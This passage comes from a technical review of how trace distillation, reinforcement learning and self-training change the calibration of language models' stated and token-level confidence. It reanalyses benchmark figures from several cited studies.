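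Four of their benchmarks test reasoning. They used the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They also took 1,500 questions from SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate subjects, and 150 logic puzzles from LiveBench. The models attempted each AIME problem and each puzzle five times. The main prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, a best guess and a percentage. The table shows each figure for the instruct model and then for the distilled one.

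| Benchmark | Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 14 billion | 11.3% → 46.7% | 0.760 → 0.342 | 0.670 → 0.847 |
| AIME | 32 billion | 9.67% → 65.7% | 0.752 → 0.240 | 0.695 → 0.813 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 14 billion | 35.8% → 54.0% | 0.469 → 0.244 | 0.637 → 0.737 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32 billion | 39.4% → 62.6% | 0.411 → 0.217 | 0.603 → 0.798 |
| SuperGPQA | 14 billion | 29.3% → 40.7% | 0.514 → 0.386 | 0.597 → 0.633 |
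| SuperGPQA | 32 billion | 31.2% → 48.1% | 0.446 → 0.352 | 0.644 → 0.659 |
| LiveBench | 14 billion | 38.0% → 58.7% | 0.540 → 0.265 | 0.489 → 0.766 |
| LiveBench | 32 billion | 42.7% → 73.3% | 0.472 → 0.152 | 0.556 → 0.777 |

All three measures improved in every row. The distilled model had the lower ECE in all 24 combinations of benchmark, size and prompt, including those with the 0-to-1 scale and the two-round prompt. But the distilled models were less well calibrated than the instruct models on factual questions.

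### How much of the gain is accuracy

The published figures put limits on how confident each model was on average. Average confidence minus accuracy is the weighted sum of the gaps in all the bins:

average confidence − accuracy = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × (average confidence in bin m − accuracy in bin m)

ECE is the weighted average of the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so it is at least as large as the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. Average confidence can therefore be at most accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that limit only if no bin is underconfident. For the 32-billion-parameter models on AIME, the limit is 0.097 + 0.752 = 0.85 before trace training and 0.657 + 0.240 = 0.90 after it.

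These numbers suggest that the model became far more accurate while its confidence stayed high. If a model gave every answer a confidence of 0.85, its ECE would be 0.753 at the instruct model's accuracy and 0.193 at the distilled model's accuracy. The measured values were 0.752 and 0.240, so higher accuracy alone could account for the whole drop in ECE.

This is an inference, because Zeng and colleagues' main results do not include average confidence. The instruct model's accuracy was 9.67%, so its underconfident bins can have contributed at most 0.097 to the ECE, and its average confidence was at least 0.66. But the distilled model's average could in principle have been as low as 0.42, if all of its calibration error were underconfidence.

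That is unlikely, because reasoning models usually state high confidence even when they are wrong. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three of these models, including Qwen3-8B, and fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5. The scores clustered at a few high values for both wrong and right answers.

The other benchmarks fit the same interpretation. Across the table's eight rows, the limit on average confidence lies between 0.76 and 0.92 for the instruct models and between 0.78 and 0.90 for the distilled ones. The limit also changes little when the questions get harder. The larger distilled model answered 73.3% of the logic puzzles and 48.1% of the SuperGPQA questions correctly, but its limit fell only from 0.89 to 0.83. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that a model whose training explicitly rewarded calibration lost 39.1% in accuracy but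 only 9.7% in average confidence between an easier and a harder mathematics benchmark.

A user still benefits if a model that states 85% confidence is now right 66% of the time instead of 10%. But the benefit comes from more accurate answers, and it will shrink on any set of questions where the new model's accuracy is as low as the old model's was on AIME.

The instruct model could also express much lower confidence. With the two-round prompt, the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on AIME fell from 0.752 to 0.289, which implies an average confidence below 0.4 if its accuracy stayed near 10%. The distilled model's ECE was 0.193 with this prompt, so its lead on AIME shrank from 0.51 to about 0.10. Its lead also nearly vanished on SuperGPQA, but stayed the same on GPQA-Diamond and grew on the logic puzzles.

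### Whether the ranking of answers improved

Higher accuracy alone is a less plausible explanation for the rise in AUROC, because a model that always states the same confidence scores 0.5 no matter how accurate it is. On AIME, the larger model's AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.813, so its stated confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

The starting figure is uncertain, though, because the instruct model got only 29 of 300 answers right (five attempts at each of 60 problems), possibly on as few as six different problems. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the AUROC gain would be about 0.06, roughly half the gain of 0.118. Repeated attempts at one problem are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

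AUROC rose on the other benchmarks too, so all eight rows show a gain and chance is an unlikely explanation. The gains were large on GPQA-Diamond and the logic puzzles and smallest on SuperGPQA, at 0.036 for the smaller model and 0.015 for the larger one. Although SuperGPQA has by far the most questions, the standard error of the difference there is about 0.02, so it provides little evidence of better ranking.

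On multiple-choice tests, higher accuracy can also raise AUROC because a smaller share of the correct answers are lucky guesses. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, and no confidence score can reliably distinguish its lucky guesses from its unlucky ones. Suppose that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. An accuracy of 39.4% then means that it knew 19% of the answers and guessed another 20% correctly. Even if its confidence scores perfectly separated known answers from guesses, its AUROC could not exceed 0.74. At 62.6% accuracy, the limit is 0.90. The measured AUROC rose from 0.603 to 0.798, or from 42% to 74% of the way from chance to the limit. Under this simple assumption, less guessing explains some of the gain but not all of it. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, guessing hardly matters.

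Zeng and colleagues were concerned that another measure, AUPRC-N, often fell after trace training. It measures how well low confidence picks out wrong answers. If a user checks answers from least to most confident, precision is the share of checked answers that are wrong, and AUPRC-N is the average precision up to the point where the user has found every wrong answer. For the larger model on AIME, it dropped from 0.959 to 0.753. They conclude that errors became harder to tell from correct answers by confidence, possibly because the remaining errors occur on more ambiguous questions.

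However, AUPRC-N depends heavily on the error rate. If the confidence scores were random, the share of wrong answers among those checked would equal the error rate, and so would the AUPRC-N. On AIME, random scores would have given the instruct model an AUPRC-N of about 0.90, because its error rate was 90%, and the distilled model about 0.34, because its error rate was 34%. The table compares the 32-billion-parameter models with this random baseline. Its last column gives the gain over random scores as a share of the largest possible gain.

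| Benchmark | Error rate | AUPRC-N | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.90 → 0.34 | 0.959 → 0.753 | 58% → 62% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.61 → 0.37 | 0.668 → 0.630 | 16% → 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 0.69 → 0.52 | 0.776 → 0.642 | 28% → 26% |
| LiveBench | 0.57 → 0.27 | 0.632 → 0.476 | 14% → 29% |

The distilled model was better than the baseline at flagging its errors on two benchmarks and about the same on the other two. AUPRC-N fell mostly because there were fewer errors to find. This agrees with the AUROC results, including the roughly unchanged result on SuperGPQA.

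### The further gain after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on top of trace training lowered ECE again on all four benchmarks for both model sizes. On AIME, ECE fell from 0.342 to 0.222 for the smaller model and from 0.240 to 0.183 for the larger one. On GPQA-Diamond, it fell from 0.244 to 0.225 for the smaller model and from 0.217 to 0.174 for the larger one. AUROC rose in six of the eight cases and fell by less than 0.01 in the other two.

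On AIME, the larger model, Skywork-OR1-32B, had a lower ECE than the distilled model it started from, even though it solved fewer problems (51.3% against 65.7%), so higher accuracy cannot explain the improvement. An overconfident model that becomes less accurate without changing its confidence should have a higher ECE. Skywork's AUROC also rose to 0.928, and its average confidence can have been at most 0.70. Its stated confidence therefore probably fell, mostly on wrong answers.

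Reinforcement learning has also made calibration worse. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, described in the previous section, rewarding correct answers made a model more overconfident. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that GRPO gave the highest accuracy of the methods it compared but left overall calibration worse than the base model's. Wang and colleagues added a reward for calibration, which lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B during training but did not raise its AUROC. The model shifted between a few high confidence values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Zeng and colleagues tested finished models from two developers, so they could not tell which part of the later training produced the gain.

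### Comparisons at nearly equal accuracy

The most direct way to remove the effect of accuracy is to use questions that both models answer about equally well. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, did this with 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a dataset on which long reasoning hardly helps. Their prompt told the model to solve the problem, assess its thinking and then pick one of ten confidence labels, from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%).

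Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B were about equally accurate (71.8% and 72.7%), but the distilled model had an ECE of 0.042, against 0.129 for the instruct model. The instruct model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence labels. The distilled model spread its answers more widely, though its confidence rarely went below 55%. On a second set of factual questions, the distilled model was slightly less accurate (49.1% against 51.7%) but had a lower ECE (0.195 against 0.297). Higher accuracy cannot explain the distilled model's lower ECE on either set.

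Yoon and colleagues' figures on harder questions also suggest that more than accuracy changed. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, the instruct model's accuracy was 33.3% and its ECE 0.431, so its average confidence was at most 0.76. With that confidence and its own accuracy of 40.1%, the distilled model would have had an ECE of about 0.36, but its ECE was 0.245. The pattern was similar on the non-mathematical part of MMLU-Pro, another multiple-choice benchmark. On the mathematical part, however, ECE rose slightly, from 0.094 to 0.105, although accuracy rose by 12 percentage points.

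In the pair of models that Yoon and colleagues tested, the format used to express confidence largely decided whether the improvement showed up in calibration or in discrimination. When the models gave a plain number instead of a label, ECE on TriviaQA was 0.195 for the instruct model and 0.184 for the distilled one, and the distilled model's ECE was slightly worse on the second factual set. AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.735 to 0.806 with plain numbers, but only from 0.769 to 0.782 with labels. The AUROC gain with labels is smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.02 between resampled sets of questions, and it disappeared when the distilled model sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.6.

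### What in the traces might help

Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model learning to try alternatives, check results and backtrack from mistakes. They cut off R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces at eleven points, from before the first word to the end, and asked for an answer and a confidence level each time. On the factual questions, its accuracy changed little as the trace got longer, but its calibration improved steadily. The instruct models showed no steady improvement, and some became worse calibrated as they wrote more.

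They also had GPT-4.1 edit the finished traces, then asked the model for its answer again. When the editor removed the abandoned attempts and kept only the steps that supported the final answer, accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 73%, but ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161 and AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.734. When it removed only phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", ECE rose to 0.109, but AUROC also rose, to 0.837. Without the hedging phrases, the model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%. It was too confident overall, but it still tended to give correct answers the higher confidence.

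These results weigh against the argument that a model trained on filtered traces never sees failure. The filter on final answers removes traces that end wrong, but it keeps those in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it. In the opening example, the model writing the trace might reach 301, check the count on a smaller range, find that it has subtracted the multiples of 10 twice, and correct the answer to 400. That trace would pass the filter, and the student would learn from both the mistake and the evidence that exposed it. Short traces that go straight to the answer, like those a small model writes in STaR, contain far fewer corrected mistakes.

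Improving calibration may not require fine-tuning. When Yoon and colleagues put three examples of the distilled model's reasoning in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's prompt, its accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 70.9%, but ECE fell from 0.135 to 0.091 and AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.784. When they made a reasoning model think longer by adding "Wait," to the end of its trace, calibration did not reliably improve.

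Zeng and colleagues' data also show some link between a model's reasoning and its confidence. On their two science benchmarks, answers with longer traces were less accurate, and the models stated lower confidence in them. In the smaller models, however, ECE rose modestly once traces passed about 10,000 tokens, so confidence did not fall enough on the questions those models found hardest.

### The choice of starting model

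When students are fine-tuned from base models but compared with instruct models, the comparison can overstate how much training improved their calibration, because instruct models are often less well calibrated than their base models.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, June 2026) compared the calibration of six pairs of base and instruct models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The test was MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and confidence was read from the probabilities of the four answer letters. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the instruct models given the same prompt. It rose to 0.22 when the instruct models were given the chat format users normally see. Calibration therefore worsened even though accuracy rose by about five percentage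 points in total.

Asking the models directly did not close the gap. Each model rated all four options, one at a time. Averaged over the six pairs, the ECE of the self-check probability was 0.10 for the base models and 0.29 for the instruct models in chat format. For stated percentages, it was 0.39 and 0.61. These values are high partly because the models were too confident in the three wrong options for each question.

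Part of the distilled models' advantage may therefore come from skipping the instruct models' post-training rather than from the traces. The tasks differ too much to subtract the calibration penalty of 0.13 to 0.22 directly from the gaps between the models. But the penalty is small next to the 32-billion-parameter models' gap of 0.51 on AIME, similar to their gap of 0.19 on GPQA-Diamond, and larger than their gap of 0.09 on SuperGPQA.

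Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that instruct models have higher confidence in an answer when it is presented as their own. Moving the same answer from the model's turn to the user's turn lowered the self-check probability by 0.16 on average and the stated percentage by 0.18. The second round of Zeng and colleagues' prompt presents the problem and solution as material for the model to review, which may be one reason the instruct model's confidence on AIME dropped so much.

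Zeng and colleagues tested two models that started from instruct checkpoints, OpenThinker2-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B. But they report only how often these models declined to answer factual questions, so we cannot tell from this test whether the gains on reasoning benchmarks hold for such models. In the previous section's experiment with an instruct model, fine-tuning on filtered traces made the model's confidence before reasoning less informative. However, Li and colleagues found that this kind of fine-tuning gave a better signal during reasoning for when to stop early than reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation, in which a teacher guides a student on text the student writes.

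A base model may not be a well-calibrated reference point. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that nearly all the base models it tested were well calibrated when they answered immediately, but became miscalibrated on mathematics questions when they reasoned first. A fair test of trace distillation would have to measure the base model's calibration while it reasons, which is difficult on problems as hard as AIME because a base model solves so few of them.

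### Traces compared with answers alone

*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers easier tasks and does include the starting model, the pretrained Llama-2-7B. The researchers fine-tuned it on 18 datasets covering arithmetic, common sense, sentiment and other language tasks. For each dataset, they had GPT-3.5 write short explanations, or rationales, and kept only those that led to the correct answer. They trained one model on the rationales and answers and another on the answers alone. They measured confidence by sampling agreement over ten samples.

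The table shows the average ECE over five datasets where rationales improved calibration most, four of arithmetic problems and one of science exam questions.

| Llama-2-7B | Answer only | Rationale, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.122 | 0.105 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.506 | 0.059 |

Fine-tuning on filtered rationales avoided the severe loss of calibration caused by fine-tuning on answers alone. The rationale-trained model was also better calibrated on average than the model before fine-tuning when both wrote out their reasoning, but most of that gain came from one of five datasets, where ECE fell from 0.251 to 0.057. On the other four, ECE changed by less than 0.05, with both increases and decreases. The rationale-trained model had a lower ECE than the answer-trained model on 12 of all 18 datasets, but lower accuracy on 11.

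Zhu and colleagues found that the two effects moved together. Across the datasets, the gain in accuracy from rationales and the improvement in ECE had a correlation of 0.97, and the fitted line was

improvement in ECE = 0.75 × gain in accuracy + 0.046

If a model were overconfident on everything and rationales changed only its accuracy, the slope would be 1 and the constant would be zero. The fitted line is fairly close to that, so most of the improvement in ECE accompanies better answers, as on AIME. The constant suggests that ECE would improve slightly, by about 0.05, on a task where accuracy did not change. Some tasks got worse in both accuracy and ECE, which also fits the line.

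Zhu and colleagues also offer a hypothesis, without a proof, for why rationales might protect calibration. When a model trains on bare answers, it can keep lowering its loss on questions it already gets right by becoming more certain of the answer. A rationale adds many more tokens to predict, which makes it harder to reduce the loss just by raising confidence in the answer. This protection probably weakens when the model trains many times on a small dataset, since the STaR models in Phan and colleagues' experiment learned to reproduce whole traces with near certainty. Zhu and colleagues trained for three passes over 20,000 examples per dataset.

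## The case that the answer depends on which confidence signal is read

The studies behind the previous two cases measured different confidence signals, among other differences. Yeom and colleagues mainly used the self-check probability, Zeng and colleagues a stated percentage, Zhu and colleagues sampling agreement, and Li and colleagues token probabilities. On a third view, such studies can disagree without any of them being wrong, because training can separately change how confident a model is overall, how well its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, and how confident its writing sounds.

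If this view is right, a fine-tuned model can look better calibrated than its starting model on one confidence signal and worse on another, even on the same questions. Several recent studies compare signals on the same model, which allows a direct test.

### Overall confidence and ranking

Sumit and colleagues separated overall confidence from ranking by retraining Qwen3-1.7B on its own short answers. With its reasoning mode turned off, the model answered 3,000 trivia questions in at most 32 tokens each. They fine-tuned it on all the answers, right and wrong, and repeated the process for five rounds. They tested each version on the same 600 multiple-choice questions from Global-MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and computed its confidence from the probabilities of the option letters.

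To calibrate the overconfident starting model, they fitted a temperature of about 10.5 on half of the test questions before the first round and never updated it. After the fifth round, they applied this temperature to the other half and subtracted the model's accuracy from its average confidence. They call the difference calibration drift. A positive drift means training has made the model more confident than its accuracy justifies.

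The standard loop barely changed accuracy (0.573 to 0.567) or AUROC (0.711 to 0.704), but confidence drifted 0.049 above accuracy. The table lists variants of this loop. The entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens, and the focal loss gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts with confidence.

| Training loop | AUROC after five rounds | Calibration drift |
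|---|---|---|
| Standard: two passes over one answer per question | 0.704 | +0.049 |
| One pass instead of two | 0.727 | −0.017 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.715 | 0.000 |
| Two answers per question, sampled without truncation | 0.742 | −0.069 |
| Focal loss | 0.742 | −0.132 |
| Half the answers replaced with reference answers | 0.720 | −0.190 |

Accuracy was between 0.563 and 0.569 in every row, so these models differ mainly in their confidence. The two loops with the best ranking left the model underconfident, and the loop with no drift did not improve the ranking significantly. Ordinary ECE would have hidden much of this. Mixing in reference answers lowered the raw ECE by 0.072, because anything that makes an overconfident model less confident looks like an improvement on that metric, but it left the model further from calibration than any other loop in the table did.

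Ranking did get worse in one respect, because accuracy on the fifth of questions where the model was most confident fell from 0.867 to 0.800 in the standard loop. AUROC hardly changed because it gives equal weight to every pair of one right and one wrong answer. A user who relied only on the model's most confident answers would therefore see more mistakes, and applying a single temperature would not fix that.

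Training a model on exact samples from its own distribution should not change it in any consistent direction. Sumit and colleagues traced the sharpening to two departures from this. The model trained twice on each answer, which pulled it towards that answer rather than its full distribution. They also used top-p sampling, which at each step considers only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 95%. If one token has a probability of at least 95%, the sampler always picks it. This happened at 73% of steps in the first round and 90% after the fifth, so the sampler cut off more of the distribution as the model sharpened.

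They used entropy, the spread of the model's token probabilities over the answers it generated, to measure how much each choice contributed. The standard loop preserved 79.5% of the entropy in each round. Turning off top-p sampling raised this to 85.6%, and training once on each answer raised it to 94.4%. With both changes, entropy stayed flat for five rounds, although only one run tested this combination. In that run, the model's confidence on the multiple-choice questions still ended 0.073 below its accuracy, so stable confidence on the training answers did not guarantee the same on the test.

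This loop shows that the number of training passes and the sampling settings alone can make a model overconfident. It used neither reasoning traces nor a correctness filter, so it cannot show how either affects confidence. Experiments on filtered traces, such as those by Zhu and colleagues and by Phan and colleagues, often involve several passes too. To attribute a model's overconfidence to the filter, a developer would need a control model trained for the same number of passes on unfiltered traces.

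One of their smaller tests comes closer to a filter. In a single run, they kept only the more confident half of each round's answers, and drift was +0.046, compared with −0.003 for a random half. A correctness filter may have a similar effect, since confidence and correctness are somewhat correlated and the filter probably also favors answers the model was already confident in.

The drift was easy to correct. In each round, they looked for the temperature T at which

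average entropy of the current model at T = average entropy of the calibrated starting model

where entropy is now the spread of the probabilities over the answer options, −Σ p log p. This requires questions but no answers. In nearly every loop, the resulting ECE was within 0.010 of the ECE from a temperature fitted on labelled data. The shortcut probably works only when accuracy stays the same, as it did here. If training on correct traces raised accuracy from 0.57 to 0.70, keeping the old entropy would hold average confidence near 0.57 and leave the model underconfident.

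### How confident a model sounds

People who read a reasoning trace judge its confidence partly from its wording, such as "perhaps" or "this must be". Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared this wording with estimates of the model's internal confidence. They split each trace into steps and had another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, rate each step's decisiveness, or how assertive it sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with human judgments on a set of short answers.

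Three methods were used to estimate the model's internal confidence in each step. One of them, Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC), uses the model's hidden states (its internal activations) to filter out weak links to the previous step, then averages the probabilities of the tokens in the current step. It adds 40% of this average to 60% of the previous step's score, so low confidence early in a trace carries forward.

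DeepConf looks at the five most likely tokens at each position, whichever one the model wrote:

c = −(1/5) × Σⱼ log P(j)

Gani and colleagues divide c by 8 and cap the result at 1. The score is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other four then have large negative log-probabilities. Five tokens with a probability of 0.2 each give c = 1.61 and a score of 0.20. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.004, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001 give c = 4.89 and a score of 0.61. Li and colleagues' token-level confidence uses the same kind of average.

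Sampling consistency is the share of continuations that are consistent with the original step when the model continues ten times from the question and the steps so far. It measures how stable each step is, whereas sampling agreement compares final answers from complete runs.

None of these methods estimates the chance that the final answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, an 8-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 was right 6% of the time, while its average internal confidence was between 0.65 and 0.73 by all three methods. What Gani and colleagues measure is faithfulness, or how closely the wording matches the internal estimate:

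faithfulness of a step = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

A model can score well on this and still be badly calibrated.

The three methods also give different results. The table shows averages over five benchmarks in mathematics, science, law and other reasoning tasks for the same student model and for QwQ-32B, a larger model trained with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

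| Model | Decisiveness | RCC | DeepConf | Sampling consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 student, 8 billion parameters | 0.717 | 0.730 | 0.766 | 0.682 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.628 | 0.813 | 0.694 | 0.760 |

QwQ-32B is the more confident model by RCC and sampling consistency but the less confident one by DeepConf. Across whole traces, the rank correlation between the decisiveness of the wording and internal confidence was 0.631 for DeepConf but only 0.104 for sampling consistency. Gani and colleagues suggest that these models may not have a single underlying uncertainty signal that every method detects.

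To test how learning from traces affects wording, they compared two instruct models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on SYNTHETIC-1, which contains two million mathematics and science traces from DeepSeek-R1. They reported two of the three internal estimates for this comparison. Each cell in the table gives the instruct model's result, then the fine-tuned model's.

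| Model | Benchmark | Decisiveness | RCC | DeepConf | Typical trace length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | AIME | 0.793 → 0.634 | 0.882 → 0.881 | 0.775 → 0.842 | 1,300 → 9,900 |
| Llama | SuperGPQA | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.841 → 0.888 | 0.739 → 0.787 | 800 → 7,300 |
| Qwen | AIME | 0.974 → 0.750 | 0.943 → 0.927 | 0.964 → 0.874 | 900 → 9,600 |
| Qwen | SuperGPQA | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.911 → 0.925 | 0.909 → 0.822 | 800 → 8,100 |

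Decisiveness fell in all four rows, while RCC changed by less than 0.05 in each. For Qwen on SuperGPQA, decisiveness dropped by 0.375 and RCC stayed near 0.92. The fine-tuned models wrote much more hesitation and self-correction, but their RCC scores don't indicate lower confidence. DeepConf rose for Llama but fell by about 0.09 for Qwen, so Qwen may have become slightly less confident internally, though by far less than its wording suggests.

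The opening example shows how this could happen. Suppose the fine-tuned model counts the integers divisible by neither 2 nor 5, writes "wait, let me check that", repeats the same subtraction and again gets 301. If the model has learned to write such phrases as a matter of style, it may write them just as fluently when nothing has gone wrong, so a reader who takes the check as a sign of caution may be mistaken.

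Decisiveness is an average over all the steps of a trace, so a model that explores several ideas and then gives a firm answer will get a low score, even though a user who reads only the answer will not notice any hesitation. Gani and colleagues did not compare accuracy, so the drop in decisiveness could have brought the wording closer to the models' real chance of being right. They also did not compare filtered with unfiltered traces, so their result concerns learning from a teacher's traces in general.

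The direction of the change also depends on the comparison model. Gani and colleagues compared an R1 student built on the Qwen3-8B base model with the standard Qwen3-8B reasoning model. The student sounded more decisive and had lower DeepConf confidence, so these two measures were closer together. Average faithfulness was 0.785 for the student and 0.546 for the standard model on Humanity's Last Exam, and 0.793 and 0.586 on a legal benchmark. Models trained on R1's traces sounded more hesitant than instruct models that wrote short solutions, but less hesitant than a model that already wrote long ones.

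Hesitant words can accompany higher token-level confidence. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) had nine models answer 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They added "So, the answer is" to the end of each trace, measured the probability of the chosen option, and used regression to find the phrases that predicted it. In R1-distilled models based on Qwen and Llama, "perhaps" and similar words predicted higher confidence, but "double check" predicted lower confidence in the Qwen-based model.

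Their test of whether the phrases cause the confidence gave less clear results. They told each model to avoid the five phrases that best predicted high confidence. The Llama student's ECE fell from 0.245 to 0.079, but its accuracy fell from 62% to 25%, about chance. The Qwen student's ECE fell slightly, from 0.334 to 0.318, but it also fell to 0.312 when they told the model to use the phrases. The phrases are therefore evidence that a model's wording and its probabilities can indicate opposite levels of confidence, but they are not yet a way to control confidence.

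### Token probabilities after a long trace

An answer token that only copies the trace's conclusion, like the 301 in the opening example, will have a probability near 1 whether or not the answer is right. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues at Amazon tested this in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, using Qwen3 models of three sizes. They sampled 64 responses to each training question from a commonsense quiz and a content-moderation dataset. The answer token had a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of responses, depending on the model and dataset, for right and wrong answers alike.

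They then replaced the reasoning behind a confident answer with a trace that had reached a different label on another question from the same dataset. The model switched to the new trace's label in 92% to 100% of cases, and its answer token still had a probability close to 1. The model had copied a conclusion about a different question, so it had no good reason to be certain.

Yaldiz and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using 500 training examples for each task. The supervised model trained only on correct labels, without reasoning traces, and answered directly. The reinforcement learning model reasoned first and received a reward for correct answers. The table shows accuracy and ECE on CommonsenseQA.

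| Model | Before training | Supervised, labels only | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.5%, 0.299 | 68.6%, 0.074 | 73.7%, 0.244 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.0%, 0.210 | 79.1%, 0.088 | 81.8%, 0.170 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 |

Reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy than supervised fine-tuning but much higher ECE. The models' confidence stayed close to 1 on every answer, so ECE improved slightly after reinforcement learning only because more of the answers were right. Accuracy plus ECE, which is an upper limit on average confidence, was 0.97 to 0.98 before training and 0.98 to 0.99 after it.

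This result provides little evidence about supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, because the supervised models did not write any traces. Yaldiz and colleagues read the supervised models' confidence from a direct answer, where the probability can still be spread over several options, and the reinforcement learning models' confidence from a token that followed a finished argument. The difference between the two columns may reflect where they read the probability as much as how they trained the model.

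Yaldiz and colleagues' result also seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that training on answers alone severely damaged calibration. But Zhu and colleagues started from a fairly well calibrated model, used far more examples and measured sampling agreement, whereas Yaldiz and colleagues started from very overconfident models and measured token probability. Any of these differences could have reversed the result.

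Reinforcement learning can make the answer token less saturated. Yaldiz and colleagues added a term that keeps the probability of a correct answer high and, when the answer is wrong, pushes the probabilities towards an even split over the options. For Qwen3-8B, this lowered ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.148 to 0.106, while accuracy fell from 83.8% to 82.4%. On a similar quiz that the model had not trained on, ECE fell from 0.049 to 0.018. The method needs wrong answers to learn from, but filtering the traces discards them.

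Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found the same saturation in vision-language models. In one test, they asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to reason through and answer 200 visual mathematics questions, then to reason further and answer each one again with all the earlier text still in the conversation. After a single repetition, the probability of the answer rose to almost 1, but the model was no more accurate. This is an effect of inference, since the model's parameters never changed. It shows how strongly earlier conclusions in the text raise the probability of a later one, but not what fine-tuning does.

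They also replaced every mention of the final answer in the trace with a mask and recomputed the answer's probability. They measured ranking with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. On OK-VQA, a set of questions about images that require outside knowledge, PRR rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the model's 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On the mathematics questions, masking the answer helped much less (0.115 to 0.200, against 0.522 without reasoning), perhaps because the steps of a calculation can determine the answer before it appears in the trace.

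Welch and colleagues compare the model with a reasoning-trained version, which helps separate the effect of writing a trace from that of training. The table shows PRR for the probability of the full answer.

| Benchmark | Instruct model, direct answer | Instruct model, prompted to reason | Reasoning-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| OK-VQA | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 |
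| Expert exam questions | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
| Visual mathematics | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |

On every benchmark, at least half of the loss appeared when the instruct model wrote a trace, without any new training. The reasoning-trained model did even worse on three benchmarks and better on the fourth. A before-and-after study would attribute all of this loss to fine-tuning if it let the starting model answer directly but read the fine-tuned model's answer token after a trace. Welch and colleagues found no such general loss when they measured confidence by agreement among samples.

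Saturation probably affects distilled language models too. In Ozaki and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen student had an accuracy of 62.7% and an ECE of 0.334, so its average confidence could have been as high as 0.96. Its AUROC was 0.502, almost exactly chance. Zeng and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.85 for the stated confidence of similar students. The two studies used different questions and prompts, but a student can apparently state a useful confidence even when the probability of its answer token is uninformative.

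### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes two quantities that studies often treat as one. Before a model reasons, its confidence can only be about whether it can solve the question. Afterwards, its confidence is about whether its answer is correct. A model could judge one well and the other poorly.

Li and colleagues' results show how much the choice of confidence signal matters. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a teacher's correct traces and trained other copies on the same problems with reinforcement learning and with on-policy distillation. They measured each model's confidence before it started reasoning, then sampled many complete traces per problem and took a majority vote. They then repeated the vote using only the 10% of traces with the highest average token confidence, which should raise accuracy if confidence identifies the better traces.

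| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among all traces | Accuracy, vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting instruct model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Fine-tuned on correct teacher traces | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The models rank differently depending on when their confidence is measured. Before reasoning, the reinforcement learning model's confidence was worse than chance, tending to be higher on problems the model would fail. After reasoning, it was the only one of the four models whose confidence clearly improved the vote. The on-policy distillation model had the best signal before reasoning, but late in its traces, its confidence became higher in wrong traces than in right ones.

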